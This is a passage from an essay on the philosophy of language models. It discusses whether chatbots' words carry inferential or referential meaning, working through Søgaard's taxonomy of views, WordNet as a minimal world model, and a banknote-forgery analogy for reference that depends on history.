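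If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we still have to explain why chatbots are so informative. They say that we pretend a competent speaker produced the words and choose the interpretation likely to teach us most. We might do the same if an ant happened to trace what looked like an English sentence in the sand. But the comparison makes chatbots' success look more mysterious than it is, because an ant wouldn't go on to answer our questions about the sentence. We need to explain a chatbot's ability to do so in terms of its internal states, whether or not we call them intentions.

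### Internal structure and history

Søgaard divides the views in this debate by which of two kinds of semantics, if either, they allow language models. *Inferential* semantics concerns relations among pieces of text, for example, that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. *Referential* semantics connects words with things in the world. He finds five views in the literature and defends a sixth.

| View | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
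|---|---|---|
| Form only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
| Internal structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's representations mirror the structure of what they are about |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes, because the model got its words from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only for models trained on people's feedback |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and communicative chains |

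His test for inferential semantics is whether a system has a world model, by which he means a broad network of concepts with recognisable relations between them. This is a low standard, since he allows that WordNet, a database of English words, can be a world model. WordNet records that a car is a kind of vehicle, but few people would say it grasps the concept *car*.

The two models that complete the sentence about Benny are a problem for the view that only communicative chains matter. Both learned from the same text, so on that view we have no reason to say that the model that relies on "slams" understands the sentence better. Søgaard thinks internal structure probably matters more for words like "red" and communicative chains more for names. This seems reasonable, since Lucy can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, but someone who had only heard the word "red" would have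 a poor grasp of the colour.

Søgaard also argues against the view that only chatbots' words refer to things. Suppose a developer trains a model further on people's feedback, but the model was already doing so well that none of its parameters change. On the chatbots-only view, its words refer to things after the training but didn't before, even though the model is the same. Søgaard finds it absurd that, if people then shared copies of both versions online, some copies would understand language and other, identical copies would not.

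It may be less absurd than he thinks. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a real one only in where it came from, and that is enough to make it worthless. If reference depends on history in this way, behavioural and internal tests would both miss it, because the copies would give the same answers and have the same activations. A tester would have to find out where each copy came from to know which of them meant anything by "square".
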